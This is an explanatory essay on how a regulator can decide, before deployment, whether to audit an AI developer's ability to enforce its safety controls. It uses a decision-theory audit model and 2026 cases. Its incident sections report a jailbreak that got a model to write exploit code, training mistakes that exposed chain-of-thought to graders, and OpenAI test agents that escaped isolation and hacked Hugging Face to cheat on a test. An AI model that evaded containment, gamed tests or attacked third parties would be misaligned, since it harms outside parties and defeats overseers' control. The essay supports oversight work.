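# Verifying before deployment that an AI developer can enforce its safety controls

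## What the regulator needs to find out

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually publish a safety framework. The framework sets out which catastrophic dangers the company tests its models for, what safeguards it will apply, and when it will hold a model back. These dangers include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework as of May 2025.

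A developer's safety regime consists of its written framework and the technical safeguards, staff and decision procedures it intends to use to keep its AI systems within stated limits. Anyone can read the framework, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the rest works. A regulator, meaning here any public body that can permit or stop the release of a model, needs to find this out before approving a model, because even good rules don't help if the developer cannot enforce them.

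### Adequacy, willingness and ability

A regulator who asks whether a developer is safe is asking about three things. Adequacy is whether the rules would keep the risk acceptably low if the developer followed them. Willingness is whether the developer means to follow them, even when doing so costs money or delays a launch. Ability to enforce is whether the developer can make them hold in practice. The three are easy to confuse because a broken rule does the same damage whether the developer ignored it or had no means of applying it.

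The clearest published version of the distinction comes from Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They grade a framework's "effectiveness" (would it work if the company adhered to it?) separately from "adherence" (will the company adhere to it?). Adherence then has three parts:

- Feasibility covers how hard the commitments are and whether the company has the skills, money and time to meet them.
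- Compliance covers who is responsible, what incentives they have and whether anyone checks on them.
- Empowerment covers whether the people doing the work have the resources and enough independence from, say, the product team.

This does not match the distinction between willingness and ability exactly. Incentives affect willingness, while monitoring staff is a skill that a company may lack. But Alaga and colleagues do describe the case that matters most here, in which a company has sound policies and its employees sincerely try to follow them but fail because they lack the means.

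Reading frameworks will not reveal that combination. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each criterion on a percentage scale, giving 0% if the provider never mentions it, 10% for a bare acknowledgment, and 50% for a structured treatment with important gaps. These scores are useful for comparing frameworks, but they mostly measure what a company has written down, and a company can write an excellent policy that nobody on its staff knows how to carry out. The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose come closer, because an outside party checks whether the company is following its framework, which they distinguish from checking whether the framework is good enough. But a finding of noncompliance doesn't show whether the company was unwilling or unable to comply.

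The regulator needs to find out whether a developer is unwilling or unable to enforce its safety controls, because the remedy differs. A large enough fine can persuade an unwilling company, but it cannot supply missing engineering by the launch date.

Airline regulators have distinguished between the ability and the willingness to comply for decades. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must find an applicant "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and to comply with the regulations before issuing a certificate. The U.S. Department of Transportation starts its fitness test with the managerial competence of the applicant's key personnel. Ability and willingness can be hard to separate in practice, as in a dispute over Boston-Maine Airways that came before a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2009). The airline's general counsel had filed forged financial documents.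 The Department reasoned that senior managers had either failed to supervise the application, which showed incompetence, or had known about the false figures and kept quiet, which showed a poor disposition to comply. Either was enough to rule out a certificate, so the Department did not have to determine which was true. An AI regulator would have to determine this if it were choosing between a penalty and a delay.

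### A rule about who may use a model

Suppose a developer adopts a control that sounds simple, which is that only people in a certain group may use a model. If keeping everyone else out would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the chief executive supports the rule and has told staff to apply it, then the developer has satisfactory answers to the first two questions.

To pass on the third, the developer has to learn a fact about each user before the model answers them, and some users will have reason to hide it. It also has to notice when one person opens an account and another uses it. It has to do both on every route to the model: its own app, the interface that software developers use, the cloud companies that resell access, and corporate contracts where one customer represents thousands of employees. The rule may also apply to the developer's own engineers. A gap in any of these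 places lets people through, and the regulator can't find it by reading the policy.

### The June 2026 access case

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public. It also gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

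Anthropic cut off everyone. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Fortune, 2026) reports the same sequence.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and replied that much weaker ones could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls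 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic he was lifting the ban on Fable after the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

The argument over the jailbreak was mostly about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. The nationality rule raised a different problem, because Anthropic was unable to apply it only to the users it covered. Anthropic had a control that worked on all users together but none that worked on only some of them. It could obey the order only by going far beyond it, which hurt American customers whom the order did not cover.

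The case is not evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to comply. The company said publicly that it disagreed with the order but was complying with it. Bove mentions a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. That could be read as reluctance, but turning down a request is different from defying an order, and the company did more than the order demanded.

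The case also doesn't prove that an AI developer can't check nationality. Anthropic had no notice, and a developer with months to prepare might do much better. Anthropic already had some identity checks. Gizmodo reported that it had added a clause to its privacy policy that same month requiring users to prove their age or identity "in certain circumstances" by uploading a document such as a passport or driver's license. Checks that apply only in some circumstances can't enforce a nationality rule that covers every user at all times, and a driver's license generally doesn't show its holder's citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls for establishing users' nationality. The classifier and a set of promises about testing and cooperation ended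 the standoff before anyone had to work out how to check nationality.

The government learned of Anthropic's inability to comply because the company announced it. A less scrupulous company could have asked users to tick a box declaring themselves American, then reported that it had complied. For some time, the regulator would have had trouble distinguishing this from real compliance.

### Why the regulator knows less than the developer

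Most of what a regulator knows about a developer's controls comes from the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what the main frontier AI laws of 2025 require companies to disclose about models they use in-house. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. Neither law requires developers to share the underlying test data or gives the regulator an independent way to check that the summaries are accurate. The European Union's Code of Practice requires a detailed report once a model goes on the market, but before that regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's processes.

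Kwon and Casper contrast AI with older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must show regulators their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Kwon and Casper conclude that governments cannot reliably tell whether AI companies follow their stated safety protocols internally. They think the problem is milder for products on public sale, because users, journalists and outside researchers find and report faults. Those reports come too late for a regulator who has to decide before the product goes on sale.

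Testing a model can reveal a good deal about whether particular safeguards resist attack, but very little about the organization around the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes in which a model sits. Their examples include a developer that fails to vet new hires and so lets in a saboteur, and one that quietly abolishes an internal governance mechanism meant to guard against such risks. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of process can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight. The nationality rule fits their argument because no test of Fable 5 would have revealed that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by citizenship.

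### Why the developer may not know either

Often the developer itself probably doesn't know whether it can enforce its safety controls, so getting it to tell the truth would not be enough. Homewood and colleagues observe that the people who implement a safety framework know more about it than essentially everyone else, including senior management and the board. They add that outside reviewers can find breaches the company has overlooked, and that employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told their superiors. Developers also have a legal reason not to look too closely, because a review showing that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence in court.

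Recent training mistakes show how this happens. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behavior. That works only if training does not reward reasoning that merely looks good, so developers try to hide the chain of thought from whatever grades the model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic failed to do this in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, and that this was at least the second such incident. Anthropic's own risk report on that model acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though the company did not consider them a significant safety risk. OpenAI also accidentally let graders see the chains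 of thought in some training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

These cases concern training rather than access, and it counts in the companies' favor that the errors came to light. But two of the best-resourced AI developers in the world had strong reasons to want this control to work, and it still failed at both, more than once at Anthropic. A company that tells a regulator it can enforce a control may therefore be sincere but wrong. The regulator learns what the company believes about itself, which is some evidence that it can enforce the control, but weaker evidence than it may seem.

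### Approve, block or audit first

The regulator cannot see whether the developer is able to enforce its safety controls. It can approve the deployment, block it, or pay for an audit before deciding. In an audit, an independent auditor with internal access to the company checks whether its controls work. The auditor might inspect records, interview staff, or try to get past a control.

In economic terms, a developer's *type* is the hidden fact the regulator cares about. The simplest version has two types, able and unable, according to whether the developer can enforce its safety regime. But a real company can be able to enforce some controls and not others. In June 2026, Anthropic could shut a model off for everybody but not for foreigners only. So it only makes sense to call a developer able with respect to the controls that a given deployment depends on.

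The *prior* is the probability the regulator assigns, before any audit, that the developer can enforce its safety controls. A regulator has a prior even if it never writes down a number. For example, an official who approves a model without inspection is acting as if the prior were high.

The *payoff* is what society gains or loses from each combination of decision and type. If the regulator approves an able developer, society gets the benefits of the model. If it approves an unable one, society faces an expected loss, averaged over the cases where something goes badly wrong and the cases where the developer is lucky. Blocking either type counts as zero by convention, although blocking an able developer deprives society of the model's benefits.

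A regulator that approves or blocks a deployment without an audit relies only on its prior belief about whether the developer can enforce its controls, so it may approve a developer that can't or block one that can. Auditing first lets the regulator base its decision on what the developer can do, but society bears the burden of the staff, computing and delay even when the developer turns out to be able. Economists call this costly verification. The US government did something similar in June, but only after deployment. It restricted Fable 5, which was already on sale, and government researchers then tested the old and new safeguards while customers waited.

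An audit is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. A regulator who is already nearly certain that the developer can or cannot enforce its controls should not pay for one. Otherwise, the choice depends on how likely the regulator thinks it is that the developer can enforce them, and on how the benefit, the expected loss and the cost of the audit compare.

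## Deciding whether an audit is worth its cost

To decide whether to audit a developer, a regulator needs four numbers: the prior, p; society's net benefit, B, if an able developer deploys; society's expected net loss, L, if an unable developer deploys; and the cost of the audit, c.

B, L and c have to be in the same unit, but the unit doesn't have to be money. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961), a founding text of this kind of analysis, suggests that patients cured or hours of research would also work.

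As an example, we use the invented values B = 10, L = 90 and c = 2. Real values are hard to estimate. With these numbers, the expected harm from a developer that can't enforce its safety controls is nine times the benefit from one that can, and an audit uses up a fifth of that benefit. We also assume, for now, that the developer doesn't change its behavior in anticipation of an audit.

### Choosing without an audit

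Blocking pays zero. If the regulator approves, society gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is

pB − (1 − p)L.

The expected value of approving is above zero when p is greater than L/(B + L), which in the example is 90/100, or 0.90. At exactly 0.90, approving and blocking are equally good, because a 90% chance of gaining 10 balances a 10% chance of losing 90. If no audit is available, a regulator should approve when p is above this threshold and block when it is below.

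So a developer that is "probably able" to enforce its controls falls far short of the standard for approval here. A regulator who approves a developer with a 60% chance of being able to enforce them expects to gain 6 and lose 36. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to set the threshold at one half. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes the 0.5 cutoff in prediction problems as a convention with no clear principle behind it, and finds that people generally haven't calculated the stakes to set the thresholds they use in practice.

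Experts' instincts can also differ widely from calculated thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis has to be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and of the treatment were mostly 2–3%, but doctors asked for their own threshold said 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about a death they cause by treating than about one they allow by not treating, and a calculation that ignores this may leave out something important. Regulators may have a similar bias. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for a useful product that never launched, has a reason to block too often.

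### Adding a perfect audit

Now suppose the regulator can buy an audit that is always right. It pays c, then approves the developer if it is able and blocks it if it isn't. The expected payoff is

pB − c.

L no longer appears in the payoff, because no developer that is unable to enforce its safety controls passes the audit. The regulator still has to compare this payoff with what it could get without an audit.

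Auditing is better than blocking when pB − c > 0, or equivalently when p > c/B. In the example, c/B is 2/10 = 0.2.

Auditing is better than approving when pB − c > pB − (1 − p)L. The pB terms cancel, leaving (1 − p)L > c, so the expected loss that the audit prevents must exceed the audit's cost. This holds when p is less than 1 − c/L, which is about 0.98.

The audit window therefore runs from 0.20 to about 0.98. Auditing a developer at 0.10 would cost 2 but bring an expected benefit of only 1, from the one case in ten where the developer turns out to be able. At 0.99, an audit isn't worth its cost either, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 0.9. The window is still wide enough that a perfect audit at this price is worth its cost even when the regulator thinks the developer is almost four times as likely to be unable as able.

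How much the audit is worth, before subtracting its cost, depends on what the regulator would have done otherwise. Below the tie at 0.90 it would have blocked, so the audit adds pB, which rises with p. Above the tie it would have approved, so the audit adds (1 − p)L, which falls as p rises. The two lines meet at the tie, where the audit is worth the most:

BL/(B + L) = 900/100 = 9.

If the audit costs more than 9, the window closes and no prior justifies it.

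The peak is at 0.90 rather than 0.50 because the regulator is least sure what to do at 0.90. At 0.50 it is less sure what kind of developer it is dealing with, but it has no doubt that it should block.

BL/(B + L) is always smaller than B, so a perfect audit in this example can never be worth more than 10, however large the possible loss. The regulator can always avoid that loss without an audit by blocking deployment. For developers below the tie, an audit doesn't make society any safer than blocking would, but it lets society benefit from deployments that the regulator would otherwise have blocked by mistake. The audit reduces harm only above the tie, where the regulator would otherwise have approved.

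### Audits that make mistakes

Real audits go wrong in two ways. An auditor checking the nationality rule from June 2026 might give a false pass by opening test accounts with foreign documents, seeing the sign-up page reject them all, and not noticing that a cloud reseller lets anyone in. Or, because the logs for the sampled week happened to be incomplete, the auditor might give a false failure to a developer whose checks work well.

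The true pass rate, s, is the probability that an able developer passes. The false pass rate, f, is the probability that an unable one does. Take s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so the audit is right nine times out of ten about either type. If the regulator approves after a pass and blocks after a failure, the expected payoff is

psB − (1 − p)fL − c.

L is back, because some unable developers now get through. Setting this payoff above zero gives the bottom of the window:

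p > (c + fL)/(sB + fL) = (2 + 9)/(9 + 9) ≈ 0.61.

For the top, compare the same payoff with approving outright. Auditing is better when

(1 − p)(1 − f)L − p(1 − s)B > c.

The first term is the harm the audit prevents by failing unable developers. The second is the benefit it throws away by failing able ones. Solving for p gives

p < ((1 − f)L − c)/((1 − f)L + (1 − s)B) = (81 − 2)/(81 + 1) ≈ 0.96.

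So a 10% error rate shrinks the window from 0.20–0.98 to 0.61–0.96, with nearly all of the shrinkage at the bottom. An audit with that error rate is useless for a developer at even odds. Out of 100 such developers, 50 are able and 50 are unable. The audit passes 45 of the able ones, which bring benefits of 450, and 5 of the unable ones, which cause losses of 450. The benefits and losses cancel, so society is worse off by the cost of 100 audits than if the regulator had blocked every developer.

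Below 0.50, even a free audit would not help, because the regulator should still block a developer that passed. Between 0.50 and 0.61, a pass should change the regulator's decision, but the gain is too small to cover the audit's cost. De Rooij and colleagues explain the lower limit for medical tests in the same way. If the disease is unlikely enough, a positive result is too little evidence to justify treatment. They add that a costly or risky test may not be worth doing even when the probability is slightly above that limit.

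### Why false passes usually matter more

False passes raise the lower end of the window much more than false failures do. The window would run from 0.22 to 0.97 if the audit made only false failures (s = 0.9, f = 0), and from 0.58 to 0.98 if it made only false passes (s = 1, f = 0.1).

The main reason is that a false failure forfeits a benefit B of 10, while a false pass causes a loss L of 90. How often each can happen also matters. If p is the probability that the developer can enforce its controls, raising the false pass rate by one percentage point reduces expected value by (1 − p)L/100, and lowering the true pass rate by one point reduces it by pB/100. At even odds, these reductions are 0.45 and 0.05. They are equal at the tie, and above it the drop in the true pass rate does more harm. At p = 0.95, the reductions are 0.045 and 0.095, because nearly all developers in that position can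 enforce their controls and a harsh auditor would stop many of them unnecessarily.

When L is much larger than B, the tie is close to 1 and most developers are below it. A regulator should lean towards a strict auditor rather than a lenient one for these developers.

Strictness only helps up to a point, though, because an auditor can get a low false pass rate by failing everybody. At the tie, an imperfect audit is worth

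(s − f) × BL/(B + L),

which is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 in the example. The window exists only if c is smaller than this. With s at 0.9 and a cost of 2, f has to stay below about 0.68. Well before that, the audit is of little use to most developers: with f at 0.5 the window runs only from 0.87 to 0.93.

The gap between s and f is also central to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which is about tests where people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Kaur shows that a test's success rate against unsafe models means little without its success rate against safe ones. If a test finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the same error rates as in the running example, then finding nothing is good evidence of safety. If it finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, f is still 0.1 but s is only 0.15. With B and L as above, that test could never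 be worth more than 0.45.

Kaur also considers a set of 520 test prompts, where an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and a safer one once in 2,000. The unsafe model gets through all 520 without a harmful answer about 59% of the time, and the safer one about 77% of the time. Because this gap is small, the test is worth at most 1.6 at the running example's stakes. It could be worth running at a lower cost, but not at a cost of 2.

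Kaur's numbers are about what models say. An audit of a developer's ability to enforce its rules would look at many other things, such as access decisions, but rare faults are hard to catch there too. An auditor who samples 300 access decisions has about a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects one decision in 1,000.

### Where the calculation comes from

This calculation uses an established method that Raiffa and Schlaifer called "preposterior analysis". Before running an experiment, the decision-maker works out the best action for each possible result, then averages the payoffs over all the results. In their terms, for a developer at the tie, the value of perfect information is 9, the value of sample information (what the imperfect audit is worth) is 7.2, and the net gain of sampling, after subtracting the audit's cost, is 5.2.

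Information has value only if it can change a decision. Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information is a standard source for this principle.

Doctors have used the same calculation for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities of disease, one below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and one above which the doctor should treat without testing. A test makes sense only between them. Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) gives formulas for both thresholds that also include the test's cost and harm. These formulas give the two ends of the audit window if an able developer takes the place of the ill patient and approval takes the place of treatment. The paper also shows that a test is worth most when treating and not treating are equally good.

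No published model appears to describe a regulator paying to find out whether an AI developer can enforce its safety regime, although some recent ones come close. The audit window is a standard calculation applied to this case and should get no more credit than that.

The closest model is in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), which is about whether organizations that rely on AI have kept the human skills they would need if it failed. An insurer starts with a 50% prior that a provider is competent and can pay for an imperfect audit. A regulator unsure whether a developer's controls are real is in a very similar position. But the model does not allow the insurer to screen providers before covering them, so the audit does not determine which providers are covered, whereas the whole purpose of a regulator's audit before deployment is to decide whether to approve it.

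*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines when a rule based on limited test data can let in every compliant provider and keep out every noncompliant one. Providers can game some attractive requirements, for example by randomizing to get around a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users. This affects how low a false pass rate a regulator can hope for, but whether the test is worth buying is a separate question. Bova's *Both eyes open* (2024) looks at an earlier stage, using evolutionary game theory to study how governments might encourage auditors to invest in better tools for examining AI systems.

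### Changing the benefit, the loss and the cost

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were. The last column uses the error rates from before, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Case | Approving and blocking tie at | Window, perfect audit | Window, imperfect audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10, L = 90, c = 2 | 0.90 | 0.20–0.98 | 0.61–0.96 |
| B doubles to 20 | 0.82 | 0.10–0.98 | 0.41–0.95 |
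| B halves to 5 | 0.95 | 0.40–0.98 | 0.81–0.97 |
| L doubles to 180 | 0.95 | 0.20–0.99 | 0.74–0.98 |
| L halves to 45 | 0.82 | 0.20–0.96 | 0.48–0.93 |
| c doubles to 4 | 0.90 | 0.40–0.96 | 0.72–0.94 |
| c halves to 1 | 0.90 | 0.10–0.99 | 0.56–0.98 |

A larger benefit to society from an able developer mostly lowers the bottom of the window, because it gives the regulator more reason to audit developers it doubts. A higher audit cost raises the bottom of the window and lowers the top.

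If the audit is perfect, a larger loss L raises only the top of the window, so the regulator should audit more developers. If the audit can make mistakes, a larger L also raises the bottom, and by more than it raises the top. Developers at 0.65 or 0.70 are worth auditing when L is 90, but when L is 180 the regulator should block them without an audit.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents that rely on stored memories. In the paper's example, an agent about to ship a parcel to an address it saved 60 days ago can ship it, check the address first, or decline. It should ship routine documents without checking, but check the address before shipping something valuable. If the check is imperfect and the possible harm is large enough, the agent should decline without checking, because the risk would be too high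 even if the check found no problem.

The same thing happens to a developer at 0.85 facing the imperfect audit. The regulator should approve without an audit if L is below about 21, audit if L is between about 21 and 377, and block without auditing if L is higher. With a perfect audit, auditing stays better than blocking however large L gets. Wang and colleagues find this too, as long as the check is cheap enough.

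This makes audits harder to use against catastrophic risks, where the possible loss L may be enormous. The bottom of the window depends on L and the false pass rate f only through their product, so if L is ten times larger, f has to be ten times smaller to keep the bottom where it was. A regulator can't rely on an audit for extreme risks just because it works well for moderate ones. For extreme risks, the regulator needs a much better audit, or it should keep blocking all but the developers it trusts most.

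Cost can also rule out an audit that is technically possible. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automating work keeps getting cheaper while checking it stays expensive, because checking requires scarce human time and experience. They expect companies to find it profitable to deploy AI systems that nobody can afford to verify. They write about checking what AI systems do, but audits of developers also need scarce experts.

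In the running example, once a perfect audit costs more than 9, or the imperfect one more than 7.2, the regulator goes back to approving only above 0.90. It then blocks most unchecked developers, including many that are able. Able developers that the regulator has no particular reason to trust therefore lose the most when audits are expensive.

### Which developer to audit first

Suppose four developers are waiting to be audited and the regulator has only enough auditors for one. The stakes and audit cost are the same as in the running example, and the priors are 0.10, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.95. The net value of an audit is how much better society does with it than with the regulator's best choice without it, minus the cost of the audit.

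| Prior | Best choice without an audit | Its payoff | Payoff with a perfect audit | Net value, perfect audit | Net value, imperfect audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Block | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.50 | Block | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.85 | Block | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | Approve | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The developer at 0.85 should be audited first. Among the developers the regulator would otherwise block, it is the closest to the tie, and the audit has an 85% chance of releasing a benefit of 10.

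The case for auditing is stronger for the developer at 0.95 than for the one at 0.10, even though the latter looks the most dangerous. The regulator will block the developer at 0.10 anyway, and nine times out of ten a perfect audit would only confirm that decision. Without an audit, the developer at 0.95 would go ahead, with a 5% chance of losing 90.

If the regulator can do a second audit, the choice of developer depends on how good the audit is. With a perfect audit, the regulator should choose the developer at 0.50. With the imperfect audit, it should choose the one at 0.95 instead, because auditing the developer at 0.50 is not worth the cost. Even a regulator with enough auditors for all four should leave out the developer at 0.10. Perfect audits of the other three are worth 12 in total, and adding the fourth lowers the total to 11.

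Differences in the stakes can outweigh differences in trust. Suppose the developer at 0.95 is releasing a model with three times the benefit and possible loss of the others, so B = 30 and L = 270. A perfect audit is then worth 11.5 after subtracting its cost of 2, and this developer would be the first to audit.

Audits may also take different amounts of time, so if auditors are the bottleneck, the regulator should compare audits by net value per week of auditor time. An audit with a net value of 3 that takes four weeks is a better use of auditors than one with a net value of 6.5 that takes ten, provided they have other useful work for the weeks saved. This comparison assumes that developers behave the same whether or not they expect an audit, but a developer that knows no auditor is coming may let its controls slip.

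Regulators might prefer a simpler rule, such as auditing whichever company has had the most incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market for AI models with a regulator that can order an audit in response to incident rates. In one mode, the regulator must wait eight months between audits. It can also fine and investigate companies, but it can't block a release, so an audit in the simulation can't determine whether a model is released.

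Incidents help a regulator estimate the prior probability that a developer can enforce its safety controls, but if the regulator can block deployment, more incidents don't always make an audit more worthwhile. With a perfect audit at a cost of 2, incidents that lower this probability from 0.99 to 0.90 are a good reason to audit. If they lower it from 0.30 to 0.10, the regulator should cancel any planned audit and block the deployment.

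## Estimating the prior, the stakes and the audit's cost

A regulator has to estimate all four numbers in the calculation, but only accurately enough to tell whether a developer falls inside the audit window.

### Starting from comparable developers

A sensible starting point for the prior is a base rate, the share of similar developers that could enforce a similar control when checked. Suppose auditors examined ten comparable controls and found that seven worked. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a small sample never produces a probability of zero or one. The estimate is then 8/12, or about 0.67.

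The estimate depends on which cases count as comparable. If three of the ten controls were rules about who may use a model, and only one of those three worked, the same method gives 2/5, or 0.40, for a new access rule. The narrower group is more relevant but much smaller. With only about a dozen frontier developers to draw on, the regulator will often have to use judgment to choose between the groups.

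No such record appears to exist for frontier AI. The nearest thing is a list of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which AI agents clearly went against what their developers or users wanted. These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the same controls held. The list also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so a company with good monitoring can look worse than one with none.

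The regulator then adjusts the base rate for what it knows about the developer. Each piece of evidence should move the prior according to how much more often it would turn up at a developer that cannot enforce its controls than at one that can.

An earlier audit is the easiest evidence to handle. In the running example, an able developer is nine times as likely to pass as an unable one, so a pass multiplies the odds that the developer is able by nine. A prior of 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1, becomes odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95. But a pass earned last year, for a different model and by staff who have since left, should count for much less.

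Missed commitments are harder to interpret. A safety report published two months late may only mean that the company cared more about something else, which is a problem of willingness. A monitoring tool the company promised but never managed to build is better evidence of inability.

A company that reports a fault in its own controls reveals a weakness, but it also shows that it can find faults. If a company reports none, it may have had none or it may not have looked. If a regulator marks companies down for every fault they report, they will report fewer.

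### Updating on a control failure

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a system for installing software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how to cheat on the test.

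OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main activity began on July 8 and peaked on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

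Suppose a developer has the same record, and a regulator had assigned a prior of 0.90 to its ability to contain agents during tests and notice quickly when containment fails. The record contains two pieces of evidence, the breakout and the late detection. The likelihoods below are invented.

Suppose that in a given year 10% of able developers and 40% of unable ones would have a breakout this serious. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the developer is able:

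(0.90 × 0.10)/(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.09/0.13 ≈ 0.69.

Suppose also that, once a breakout has happened, 25% of able developers and 75% of unable ones would fail to notice until after the victim had gone public. Then

(0.69 × 0.25)/(0.69 × 0.25 + 0.31 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.

The imperfect audit's window runs from 0.61 to 0.96. The breakout alone would leave this developer inside that window, so it would still be worth auditing. Given the late detection as well, the regulator should block the developer without an audit.

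That conclusion depends heavily on how often a capable developer would have missed the incident for a week, which nobody has measured. METR called the incident extraordinarily complex, so perhaps even a capable developer would usually have missed it for that long. If 60% of capable developers would have been as late, the final figure is 0.64 instead of 0.43, and the audit is worth its cost again. But Fortune reports that activity leading up to the breach began in May, which gave the company more time to notice. A regulator should write down its likelihoods so that others can see which one the decision depends on most.

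METR's report, the press coverage and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which says that existing safeguards failed, all describe one incident, so reading all three doesn't justify three separate updates to the prior. A failure to contain agents in a test is also weak evidence about a different kind of control, such as whether the same company could check its users' nationality, except to the extent that the same managers and engineers are responsible for both.

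### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

The developer will often rate its chances of enforcing its safety controls higher than the regulator does. One response is to let it deploy and make it pay for any damage, on the theory that it will then bear the cost of misjudging itself. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this may not work.

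In their model, a developer can release an AI system to some users in a first period, learn from the results, and then release it widely or withdraw it in a second period. The system may harm people who don't use it. The developer expects less of this harm than the rest of society does, and neither side changes its mind on hearing the other's view.

A tax equal to the damage that actually occurs works well if everyone has the same beliefs, because the developer then weighs the harm as society would. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less tax than society expects, so it releases systems that society would hold back. A developer that is certain no harm will occur ignores the tax.

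In the running example, suppose the regulator thinks there is a 0.80 chance that the developer can enforce its safety controls, the developer thinks the chance is 0.98, and the developer would keep the whole benefit of 10 and pay the whole loss of 90. The regulator expects deployment to cause society a net loss of 10. The developer expects to gain 8, so it deploys. To stop it, the regulator would have to threaten a total penalty of more than 490, over five times the damage. It could calculate that figure only if it knew the developer's estimate, and the developer might not have enough money to pay. When Guerreiro and colleagues cap the tax at the developer's revenue, taxing actual damage fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

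The regulator could instead charge for expected damage before release, using its own estimate. In the example the charge would be 18, more than the developer could hope to gain, so it would not deploy. In the model, too, upfront taxes can correct the decision to release widely, but they work less well at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it values testing more than society does and tests on too many people. A tax that fixes this has to adjust for the developer's beliefs, with optimists paying more. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they have a reason to feign pessimism so that they pay less.

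Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control does better. The regulator sets the size of the test, then permits or forbids full release based on the results. The developer's private belief no longer matters, because every type of developer in the model sells as many licenses as the regulator allows. A tax could achieve this only if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose a different test size, which amounts to an approval rule.

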